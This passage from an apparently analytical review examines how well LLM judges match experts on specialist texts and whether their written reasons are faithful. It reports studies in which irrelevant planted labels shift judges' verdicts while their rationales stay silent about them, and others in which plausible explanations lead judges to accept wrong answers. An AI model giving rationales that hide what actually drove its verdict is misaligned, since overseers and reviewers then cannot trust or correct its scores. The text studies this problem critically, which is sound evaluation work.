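| Understanding | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
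| Safety | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The judges' scores followed the experts' closely on guidance and informativeness, and fairly closely on empathy, though the judges rated empathy too generously. If the excess is constant, a tester could subtract it. Some of the figures are very uncertain because they rest on only nine models. For Gemini on relevance, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.77.

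Averaging over 1,000 conversations also hides errors on individual replies. The published error statistics allow a rough estimate of the correlation between judge and experts on single replies:

r = (s_e² + s_j² − (MSE − b²)) / (2 × s_e × s_j)

Here s_e and s_j are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's ratings, MSE is the mean squared difference between them, and b is the average excess. For o4-mini on guidance, both standard deviations are 1.08, the MSE is 1.11 and b is 0.44, so r is about 0.61. The same judge's agreement on the nine model averages was 0.95. A developer choosing between chatbots could therefore rely on its guidance ratings much more than a clinic checking each reply could.

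Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may require expertise that current models lack. Another possible cause of the low safety figures is that the experts gave all nine models similar average safety ratings, between 4.46 and 4.96, which leaves little difference for a judge to reproduce. With two raters, the intraclass correlation is (M − E) / (M + E), where M measures the variation between models and E the remaining disagreement between judge and experts. For o4-mini, the correlation was low on safety because M was only 0.031, compared with 0.890 on guidance, even though E was smaller on safety (0.018 against 0.024).

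The ratings of individual replies are more worrying. On safety, o4-mini gave nearly every reply full marks, with an average of 4.97 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The experts marked some replies down, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.73. A judge like o4-mini would be of little use for finding the rare dangerous reply, even if its average looked about right.

The experiment didn't vary CoT. Its prompt told the models to give the scores first and a short explanation last. One of the four, o4-mini, is a reasoning model and would still have reasoned before answering, but some appendix tables list the same results under GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. Whichever model it was, it did best of the four on guidance and worst on safety, so the results don't show a general effect of reasoning.

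### Ninety-five models on patient records

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt that asked only for the answer with a CoT prompt that asked for a step-by-step analysis first. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included diagnosing a disease, extracting drugs or events from a note, assigning medical codes, answering questions and writing summaries.

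The CoT prompt lowered the average score of 82 models, or 86.3% of those tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. The largest gain was 2.2 points. The researchers then tested four models with four more pairs of prompts, including one that told the model to reason "like a clinical expert", and CoT lowered the average score every time.

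Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that CoT harms more capable models less. On average, the top fifth of models lost 5.8% of their score with CoT, and the bottom fifth lost 9.9%. However, their full results show that the top fifth lost more points, about 2.4 on average compared with less than 2 in the bottom fifth. The weak models lost a larger share mainly because they started with lower scores.

The experiment included eight sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, so the full results also separate the effect of the CoT prompt from that of built-in reasoning. The table shows four of the eight sizes.

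| Model | Thinking off, direct | Thinking off, CoT | Thinking on, direct | Thinking on, CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, thinking raised the score at all eight model sizes, by about 2 to 6 points. Adding the CoT prompt to a thinking model lowered the score at seven of the eight. The drop therefore came with the instruction to write an analysis in the visible answer, not generally with reasoning before the answer.

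Formatting may account for part of that decline. The scoring programs had to extract the final answer from the response, and some tasks required a complete list of events with all their attributes. A model could interpret the note correctly, write a long analysis and then fail to give the answer in the required form. Wu, Xie and colleagues limited one analysis to models that produced valid CoT responses more than 90% of the time, which suggests that invalid responses were a problem for some of the others.

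Other results suggest errors in the reasoning itself. The researchers sorted four models' responses by reasoning length and compared CoT with direct answers on the same items. The relative drop in score from CoT grew with length, from about 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for Me-LLaMA 70B, a model trained on medical text. Harder cases tend to produce longer reasoning, but direct-answer scores fell much less on those cases. The drop from CoT was smaller when the reasoning used more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. These correlations don't prove that shorter reasoning or fewer abbreviations would improve the answers.

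For the error analysis, OpenAI's o3 examined the reasoning of four models on three difficult tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting whether a patient would die. The table shows the percentage of responses with each type of error.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported or false claim | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
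| Important fact omitted | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning incomplete | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

Medical training did not protect Me-LLaMA. The researchers attribute this to the training's focus on medical questions and answers instead of long patient records. A clinician who reviewed a sample also found cases where a model mistook a patient's past condition for a current one.

A judge often has to do the kind of reading these tasks require before it can score a text, though most of the tasks do not themselves involve scoring. To mark a summary of a hospital stay, it must work out whether the patient has pneumonia now or had it five years ago. If its reasoning gets this wrong, it may penalise a correct summary and give a persuasive explanation. The size of the loss is less likely to carry over, because a judge sees a finished text, may have a reference answer, and returns one score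 instead of a long structured list. It is safest not to assume that a CoT prompt improves clinical scoring without testing it on the clinical texts in question.

### Marking answers on mechanical ventilation

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, compared ChatGPT's marks with a human examiner's on 557 answers by 215 students. The students were taking an online postgraduate course about breathing machines in intensive care. ChatGPT received each answer with the question and the examiner's rubric, and the researchers averaged its marks over five runs. They did not use CoT, but name it as a possible improvement, along with adding examples and rewriting the rubrics for a language model.

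ChatGPT's marks varied little from run to run but were often far from the examiner's. They were 1.34 points lower on average on a ten-point scale, and more than 60% differed from the examiner's by over a point. Adding 1.34 points to every mark wouldn't have solved the problem, because the intraclass correlation was only 0.27 even when the constant difference was ignored, and 0.09 when it was included. Jade and Yartsev also report a Cohen's kappa of −0.08, but kappa depends on exact matches, which are unlikely when one set of marks is an average of five runs.

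They then calculated agreement for each type of rubric item. The figures in the table do not reflect constant differences. "Analytic" items here are those that combine several qualities in one mark; the term does not refer to rubrics that score each criterion separately.

| Type of item | Example | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist | One mark for each of four named forms of breathing support | 0.21 |
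| Prescriptive | Up to 1 mark for a correct, detailed and well-structured account of one treatment | 0.09 |
| Evaluative | Up to 4 marks for explaining how evidence supports the chosen rescue techniques | 0.07 |
| Analytic | Up to 2 marks for the number and quality of rescue techniques | 0.04 |

Under the last item, a student gets 1.5 marks for naming one valid technique and another that is "not on the list" but still reasonable. The rubric leaves the examiner to decide what counts as reasonable. An intensive-care doctor knows which unlisted techniques are reasonable. A language model scoring the answer would need the same knowledge, and would also have to draw the line where the examiner does. Reasoning could help the model compare a technique with the details of the case, but it could not show how lenient this examiner was.

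Missing expertise doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because agreement was low even on checklist items, where the judge mostly had to look for named treatments. The examiner may have accepted looser wording than the rubric suggests, or the marks may have varied too little to give a high correlation. Only one person marked each answer for the comparison, so the study can't show how closely a second specialist would have agreed with the first.

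### Drilling reports and human rights cases

Two further studies test LLM judges on text that is hard to assess without professional training. The first, *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* by Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, used sentences that models wrote from sensor data for the daily reports of oil and gas drilling crews. It compared LLM judges with human experts at scoring how well these sentences matched a reference.

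In one example, the reference describes lowering equipment for a 12¼-inch hole from 6,213 to 6,401 feet and washing down the last section. The model's sentence mentions drilling, a 12½-inch hole and slightly different depths. The two sentences look alike to an outsider because they share abbreviations and have similar numbers, but a drilling engineer would see that the hole size and activity are wrong.

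With the simplest prompt, the judge gave one overall score. A more detailed prompt listed eight weighted criteria, with half the weight on matching the main operation and 6.25% on other details such as lost drilling fluid. In a third version, a separate program combined the criterion scores so that the judge didn't have to do the arithmetic. According to Benzine and colleagues, only judges with at least 70 billion parameters kept track of the complex requirements, and they agreed with the experts much better with the structured instructions. Smaller judges misapplied the weights, and the extra structure made their errors worse.

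The structured prompts required the score on the first line and the reason on the second, so they did not use CoT before the score. The improvement came from telling the judge what experts value. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* recommends putting such knowledge into the rubric, but the published summary and poster give no sample size, so the strength of this evidence is hard to assess.

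The legal study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), trained a small classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Two automatic methods then extracted the passages that seemed to explain its predictions. For ten cases, a legal expert also selected passages by hand, making 30 sets of extracts. A second expert judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to establish one.

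Four of the experts went through twelve pilot decisions and revised the guidelines before they settled on when an extract "supports" a conclusion. The second expert then found that one automatic method failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other failed both in seven. Many extracts were fragments with no clear meaning, such as "stated that, based".

Three open-weight judges assessed the same 30 sets. The table shows their agreement with the second expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, with and without four examples that the expert had already assessed and explained.

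| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, examples | Supports, no examples | Supports, examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Agreement was low, but 30 sets are too few for precise estimates. The best result was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The experts' explained examples helped Gemma and seemed to hurt Llama, though these differences may be noise. The judges had to explain their answers, but Namazov and colleagues did not compare this with asking for a verdict alone. All three judges are older models, so newer ones might do better.

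### Judges that came close to experts

The error analysis by Wu, Xie and colleagues contains one of the better results for a reasoning judge. A clinician checked o3's work on a random sample of 200 items and confirmed 97.2% of the unsupported or false claims, 97.8% of the omissions and all of the incomplete reasoning that it had flagged. These percentages measure how often o3's flags were correct, not how many errors it missed, so a judge that flagged only the most obvious errors could score just as highly.

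This judge's prompt also included the patient's text, the correct answer and detailed definitions of each type of error, with examples such as leaving out the dose of an antibiotic, so it did not have to make the diagnosis itself or guess what the reviewers would count as an omission. The prompt asked for each verdict before the explanation, but o3 reasons before it answers anyway. Without a comparison that held back the correct answer or used a model without reasoning, we can't tell which of these features made the flags so accurate.

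In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports produced by AI systems. Human experts judged ten of the same pairs, with five experts per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another (58%), and matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

By the formula used for the dietitians, two experts would agree 58% of the time if each had a 70% chance of picking the consensus choice (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge that always picked the consensus choice would then agree with individual experts 70% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's 68%. But with only ten pairs, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than a typical expert. The low agreement among experts also means there was less of a shared standard to match than in dietetics. The comparison did not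 test GPT-5.5 with different amounts of reasoning.

One result in law is more favourable. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, compared an LLM judge with four legal experts on 50 randomly chosen cases. The rank correlation was 0.77 for verdict consistency, 0.71 for logical reasoning, 0.63 for application of the law and 0.45 for factual consistency. On a separate categorical prediction, kappa was 0.45, which *AppellateGen* describes as substantial, although it is moderate by common guidelines.

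These figures are better than most of those for the human rights cases and come from more cases. But the tasks are very different, because a complete judgment gives a model judge an argument to follow, while the human rights extracts were often broken phrases that even a lawyer couldn't interpret. The correlation was lowest for consistency with the facts, which suggests that a model judge can assess the logic of a legal text better than it can check the facts the logic depends on. The validation has no separate result for scoring without reasoning.

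A judge can also do well across most of a field and fail in one part of it. *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) had a judge and human experts score reports on six kinds of climate analysis. In five of them, the two scores differed by an average of 0.33 to 0.55 points. For atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, the average gap was 1.92 points. *CLIMATEAGENT* suggests that these reports have stricter requirements for maps and need finer spatial analysis, which an expert may weigh differently from a judge. An average over all six kinds would have hidden most of the problem. This comparison didn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

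The choice of judge matters too. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) had four LLM judges assess 100 items from humanitarian situation reports on Cyclone Idai, half written by professionals and half by machines. One author labelled the same items without seeing the judges' answers. All four judges reached at least 70% raw agreement with these labels, but only Gemini also reached a kappa of 0.7. Another judge, Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 on the professional reports and 0.47 on the machine-written ones, so testing it only on professional reports would have overestimated how well it judges machine-written ones. As in the climate study, the published agreement figures don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the model.

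## Do the written reasons show what produced the score, and can a reviewer rely on them?

A reviewer who lacks the expertise to check a specialist answer can rely on the judge's written reasons only if they are faithful, meaning that they name the features that produced the score. Reasons that are sensible and fit the answer can make a score seem safe to accept even when they are not faithful. In experiments with planted cues, LLM judges often left out a feature that had changed their verdict.

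A rationale can be accurate without being faithful, that is, without showing what produced the score. Suppose a judge gives an essay 3 out of 6 and writes that the transitions are abrupt and the conclusion repeats the introduction. Both criticisms are true, but the prompt also stated that the author had left school early, and without that sentence the same judge would have given the essay a 5. A teacher who compares the rationale with the essay will find nothing wrong, because that comparison can't show that the sentence about schooling lowered the score.

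### Planting a cue

To find such omissions, a researcher plants an irrelevant cue, as in the earlier bias tests, and checks whether the written reasons mention it. If the cue changes the verdict and the reasons don't mention it, the reasons are unfaithful. Faithful reasons need not mention a cue that leaves the verdict unchanged.

The method comes from work on question answering. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models towards a particular answer. The models justified that answer in their chains of thought without revealing the manipulation. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, hid the answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

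*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the method to two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended it to six judges and more kinds of cue. The six were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all well behind current models.

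Each judge compared 100 pairs of factual explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers in simple language, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. It chose the better text and gave a brief reason. After the two texts, the prompt gave each a false label, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. Other labels described the source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. The judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the texts in the same order.

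### Large shifts and silent reasons

The researchers report two figures for each label. The verdict shift rate measures how much the verdicts change when the labels swap places. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the label.

With date labels on factual explanations, GPT-4o had a shift rate of 30 points and never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons and still had a shift rate of 32 points. The table shows three kinds of label on the stories. "Mentioned" is the percentage of reasons that refer to the label.

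| Judge | 2025 over 1950: shift | Mentioned | Human over language model: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
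| Llama 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The clearest case is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for stories labelled as new, where the label shifted its verdicts by 71 points and its reasons never mentioned the date. Age labels also shifted verdicts on the stories, always towards the author labelled as older, and no judge mentioned them. Gender labels had little effect. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23 points on the stories, where judges mentioned the label in 2% of their reasons, and 18 points on the factual explanations, where they mentioned it in 10%.

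A sensible reader might mark down an explanation of black holes from 1950 because it is probably out of date, so a date can be relevant. A judge that lowered a score for this reason could have written it in the rationale, but GPT-4o never did.

### Two definitions of a shift

Marioriyad and colleagues first define the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but under their tables they define it as the difference between two selection rates. The published figures must follow the second definition, since some are negative and a proportion can't be negative.

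In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when that explanation had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. This difference of 30 could arise if exactly 30 verdicts changed, all towards the newer label, or if 58 changed towards the newer label and 28 towards the older one. The share of changed verdicts is therefore somewhere between 30% and 86%.

The difference is the better measure of bias because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. A shift of 30 points is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, 58 changes against 28, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

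Small shifts are much less certain. On factual explanations, GPT-4o's verdicts favoured the human label over the language-model label by only 6 points. If 20 verdicts changed, 13 one way and 7 the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The ranking that both papers report (expert over human over language model over unknown) depends partly on differences this small. The later paper also does not independently confirm the earlier one for GPT-4o, because most of that model's figures are identical in both.

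The method also detects only the cues that a tester plants. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o chose the first story in 77% of pairs when that story had the newer date and in 61% when it had the older one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 77% and 73%. Both judges favoured the first story under either label. The researchers never swapped the order of the stories, so this could be position bias, or the better story may have come first more often.

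### What a mention proves

Faithful reasons would mention the date only when it affected the result. If the date decided at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 comparisons, at least 30 of its explanations should have mentioned it, but none did.

Qwen3-235B is harder to assess. It mentioned the date in more than half of its reasons. If the date changed close to the minimum of 32 verdicts, that is enough mentions to cover every changed verdict, so the reasons may have disclosed the bias each time. Checking this would require a count of mentions among only the changed verdicts, which Marioriyad and colleagues don't report.

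Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it had an effect, either. On factual explanations, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons and 25% of Gemma 3 27B's, although the shifts were −3 and 0 points. A reviewer who read those reasons might conclude that ethnicity influenced the verdicts and overlook the date, which had a much larger effect.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the model's failures to mention the cue. It asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", considering correctness and clarity. A model that takes this literally will list the merits of the winning response, whatever led it to choose that response. Asking which information in the prompt influenced the verdict would test more fairly whether the model can report the cue. Reviewers still face the same practical problem, because most scoring prompts ask for this kind of justification.

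### Reasons written after the verdict

The prompt in both papers' appendices requires the judge to return only a data object with two fields, the selected response and then the reason. A judge without built-in reasoning therefore gives its verdict before writing any reasons. For such a judge, these experiments test explanations of a finished verdict rather than chain-of-thought prompting, although both papers discuss their results as evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning.

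The test would be easy to repeat with the fields reversed. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models for a similar object with the explanation before the verdict. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could produce it. A plain instruction to put the verdict at the end gave less consistent results.

Writing the reasons before the score would let them affect it, but wouldn't guarantee that they are faithful. Suppose a judge reads that an explanation dates from 1950 and writes, "The account is dated and hard to follow. Score: 2." With a 2025 label, it would have called the same account clear and given it a 4. The score followed from the written reasons, but the label had shaped those reasons. A reviewer would see the complaint about clarity without seeing that the label caused it.

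The label could also affect the score directly, so that the judge writes the same paragraph under both labels but gives a 2 in one case and a 4 in the other. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher could paste the reasons written under one label into the prompt with the other label and ask only for a score. If the score follows the pasted reasons, the label affects the score through what the judge writes, but if it follows the new label, the written reasons have little effect. Neither paper includes this test.

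The papers also don't establish whether judges that reason at length would mention the labels more often. None of the six judges in the 2026 paper is a dedicated reasoning model. In 2025, Marioriyad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, but they don't report whether that mode was on. Its brief reasons never mentioned a label. The hint experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues show that long reasoning can also omit an influence, though those models were answering questions, not judging texts. But the chemistry case in which DeepSeek-R1 gave in to a cited authority suggests that a trace can sometimes show an influence that a short justification would leave out.

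### Biased answers without biased reasoning

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, come closer to testing the link between reasoning and answers, although their models answered questions about people. They used BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, without saying who did it, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions include the missing facts, which the model should follow even if they contradict a stereotype.

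Five small open models answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

Rajwal and colleagues conclude that biased answers don't always come with biased reasoning, "unlike human beings". The experiment included no human participants, so it doesn't support that comparison. The low correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation can't reach 1 when biased reasoning and biased answers occur at different rates. Suppose 10% of a model's reasoning is biased and 30% of its answers are, and every piece of biased reasoning leads to a biased answer. The highest possible correlation is then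 √((0.1 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.9)), or about 0.51. Two thirds of the biased answers would come with unbiased reasoning, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would miss them.

Errors in the labels would lower the correlation further. Llama 3 70B may have misjudged some of the reasoning, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes.

Their last experiment resembles the pasting test. They put biased or unbiased reasoning into the prompt and had the model answer again. All five models generally gave fairer answers when given unbiased reasoning they had written themselves, and did worse when given biased reasoning. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less. The reasoning therefore influenced the answers, but it can still be an incomplete account of them. This is probably the most useful way to think of a judge's rationale too.

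Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some of the five models fairer and others less fair.

### Looking inside the judge

Besides reading the written reasons, researchers can look for the cause of a score in the model's activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* also did this for three open models as they scored answers from 1 to 10. The researchers selected answers whose score moved by at least two points when they added a cue. They compared the activations with and without the cue, and reduced the differences to a single direction for each type of bias.

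They then changed the activations directly. When they added the direction for majority opinion to an answer with no cue, Llama 3.1 8B scored it as if the prompt had contained a note that most reviewers disliked it. This moved the distribution of scores by 3.43 points, while random directions of the same size moved it by 0.31 on average. Subtracting the direction from answers that did have the note removed about 61% of the gap between their scores and the scores without the note.

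This is much stronger evidence about causes than a rationale, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause and the score changed. They note that the direction is enough to shift scores, but the cue may also work in other ways. They also derived the direction from answers with large score changes, so it may describe weaker effects less well.

The same directions can be used to predict which cues will lower a score. A simple linear model that used them did this with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to find the directions, while a language model that read only the text reached about 0.63. A reviewer who reads the answer and looks for suspicious cues has much the same information as that language model. It is also hard to guess whether a cue will raise or lower a score. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note saying that most earlier reviewers had rated an answer highly lowered the answer's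 score by about half a point on average.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* doesn't compare the internal signal with written reasons, because its activation experiments used prompts that asked only for a score. In a separate test, the researchers varied the prompt for GPT-4.1, whose activations weren't available. The table gives the average number of points lost when they added a negative cue.

| Instruction | Score only | Reasoning first |
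| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark fairly | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Mark very strictly | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Asking GPT-4.1 to reason first did not clearly reduce the penalty under either instruction. The irrelevant cues still affected the score, whatever the model wrote before it. The results don't include how often the model's reasoning mentioned those cues.

A school or clinic using a commercial model won't have the access to the model's internals needed to check activations, but it can still repeat the scoring with the suspected cue removed.

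### Reasons that resemble a human scorer's

Another way to check a judge's reasons is to compare them with those of an expert who scored the same work. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) does this for 30 emails by American college students of Mandarin. The task came from an Advanced Placement exam and was scored from 0 to 6. Seven language models and a certified human rater scored the emails and wrote rationales, and a second rater gave only scores.

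The researchers turned each rationale into a numerical vector and measured how similar the model's was to the human rater's, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. If similar reasons lead to similar scores, the rationales should be most alike when the scores match, but they generally weren't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average similarity was 0.57 when its score matched the rater's and 0.62 when it was one point off. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.46 and 0.54.

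The model with the most human-like rationales wasn't the best scorer. When the model and human scores matched, OpenAI's o1 had the highest average similarity to the human rationales, 0.60, but its weighted kappa with the first rater was only 0.66. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.86, close to the 0.87 between the two human raters. When GPT-4o's score was one point away from the rater's, the average similarity of its rationales was just 0.46.

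These comparisons are rough. With 30 emails and seven models, some averages cover only a few cases. Before measuring similarity, Hua and colleagues removed all non-English characters, which would delete any Chinese phrase that a rater quoted as evidence. They also removed common function words using a standard list that includes "not", so "clear" and "not clear" could become identical. Two rationales on the same topics with similar vocabulary can therefore score as similar even when they disagree.

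Better measurements would still not test faithfulness. A judge could choose the score for some other reason and then write an examiner's usual comments on grammar and organisation. A rationale that resembles human reasons is more convincing to an examiner, but this is useful only if the examiner has another way to check the score.

### Plausible explanations and the next judge

Models often read explanations too. In one set-up that Biskupski and Kleber tested, a second judge receives the first judge's explanation and verdict, with instructions to correct any errors. This review depends on the second judge detecting when a well-written explanation supports a wrong conclusion.

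In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability in 14 models that can read images. Each model saw a picture, such as a medical image or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer. It rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, without a reference answer. GPT-5.4 mini produced the 180 proposed answers, 96 of which were wrong.

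The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. In one condition, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification for the answer. In another, the judge saw the chain of thought GPT-5.4 mini had written along with the answer. A third condition used 41 techniques of deliberate persuasion. The table shows the percentage of wrong and correct answers that the judges rejected.

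| Judge | Wrong answers: no explanation | Plain | Chain of thought | Correct answers: no explanation | Plain | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 14 | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
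| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 63.5 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 21.4 |

On average, a plain justification lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points and a chain of thought lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective, at 12.5 points. The effect was larger in the open models, at about 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna became more accepting on a second set of images.

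The judges also rejected fewer correct answers. This raises the possibility that the explanations helped them as much as they misled them. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its general readiness to accept an answer (c):

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ (z(W) + z(C))

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily. On the average figures in the table, a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, so the judges accept answers more readily without getting much better at spotting errors. When the values are calculated separately for each judge, c also falls clearly and d′ shows no clear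 change.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points from 58.3%, because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which nearly made up for the extra wrong ones they accepted. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations did little harm.

The judges responded to the content of the explanations, not just to the added text. Generic filler made them slightly less likely to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less likely to. Even when judges had rated a wrong answer definitely incorrect on their own, they accepted it 36 to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with filler.

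Knowing the answer gave the judges some protection against persuasive explanations. They answered only 52% of the main questions correctly themselves. On an easier set, they answered 93% correctly and rejected 84% of planted wrong answers, but the rejection rate fell to 77% when those answers came with persuasive explanations. This drop was about half as large as on the main questions, but it occurred on answers that most of the judges were able to reject. In specialised fields, a reviewing model is more likely to face questions it can't reliably answer, as the judges did on the main set.

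Explanations still raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers when the judges reasoned before their verdict. Cai and colleagues give a single range for this variation and several numerical scales, an increase of 8 to 15% of the scale, compared with about 14% in the main experiment, so it's unclear whether reasoning first reduced the effect. Judges rejected more wrong answers on average when they were told to be conservative or when they answered the question themselves first, but not every model improved.

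A second judge reviewing a score has a slightly different task, because it reads reasons for a score rather than for an answer to a question. The experiment also used images, where text can compete with visual evidence. Still, it is risky to show a reviewing model the first judge's explanation before the reviewer reaches its own verdict.

### Human graders who read the explanations

People can benefit from a judge's output. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 10 trainee teachers and 5 experienced ones graded 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They first graded alone, then saw a model's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their marks. The table shows their average agreement with the official scores, measured by weighted kappa.

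| Graders | Alone | After seeing the model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Model alone | 0.73 | |

The trainees' improvement was statistically significant and the experienced teachers' was not. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model's feedback raised trainees to the level of experts, because the remaining difference between the assisted trainees and the unassisted experts wasn't significant. With only 5 experts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were equal.

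The trainees would have agreed more closely with the official scores if they had copied the model's scores. The model's agreement was 0.73, while theirs was 0.66 with its help. They may therefore have improved by moving partway towards the model's more accurate scores, without learning anything from the explanations. The experienced teachers' final scores agreed with the official ones more closely than either the model's scores or their own earlier marks did, which is better evidence that they combined the model's assessments with their own.

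The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the graders received the scores, confidence and explanations together. It also had no group that graded the essays a second time without seeing the output. The experienced teachers' marks became more alike after they saw it, which could mean that their marking became more accurate or that the same suggestions moved their marks in the same direction. The same doubt applies to the markers in Masikisiki and colleagues' study who adopted ChatGPT's scores.

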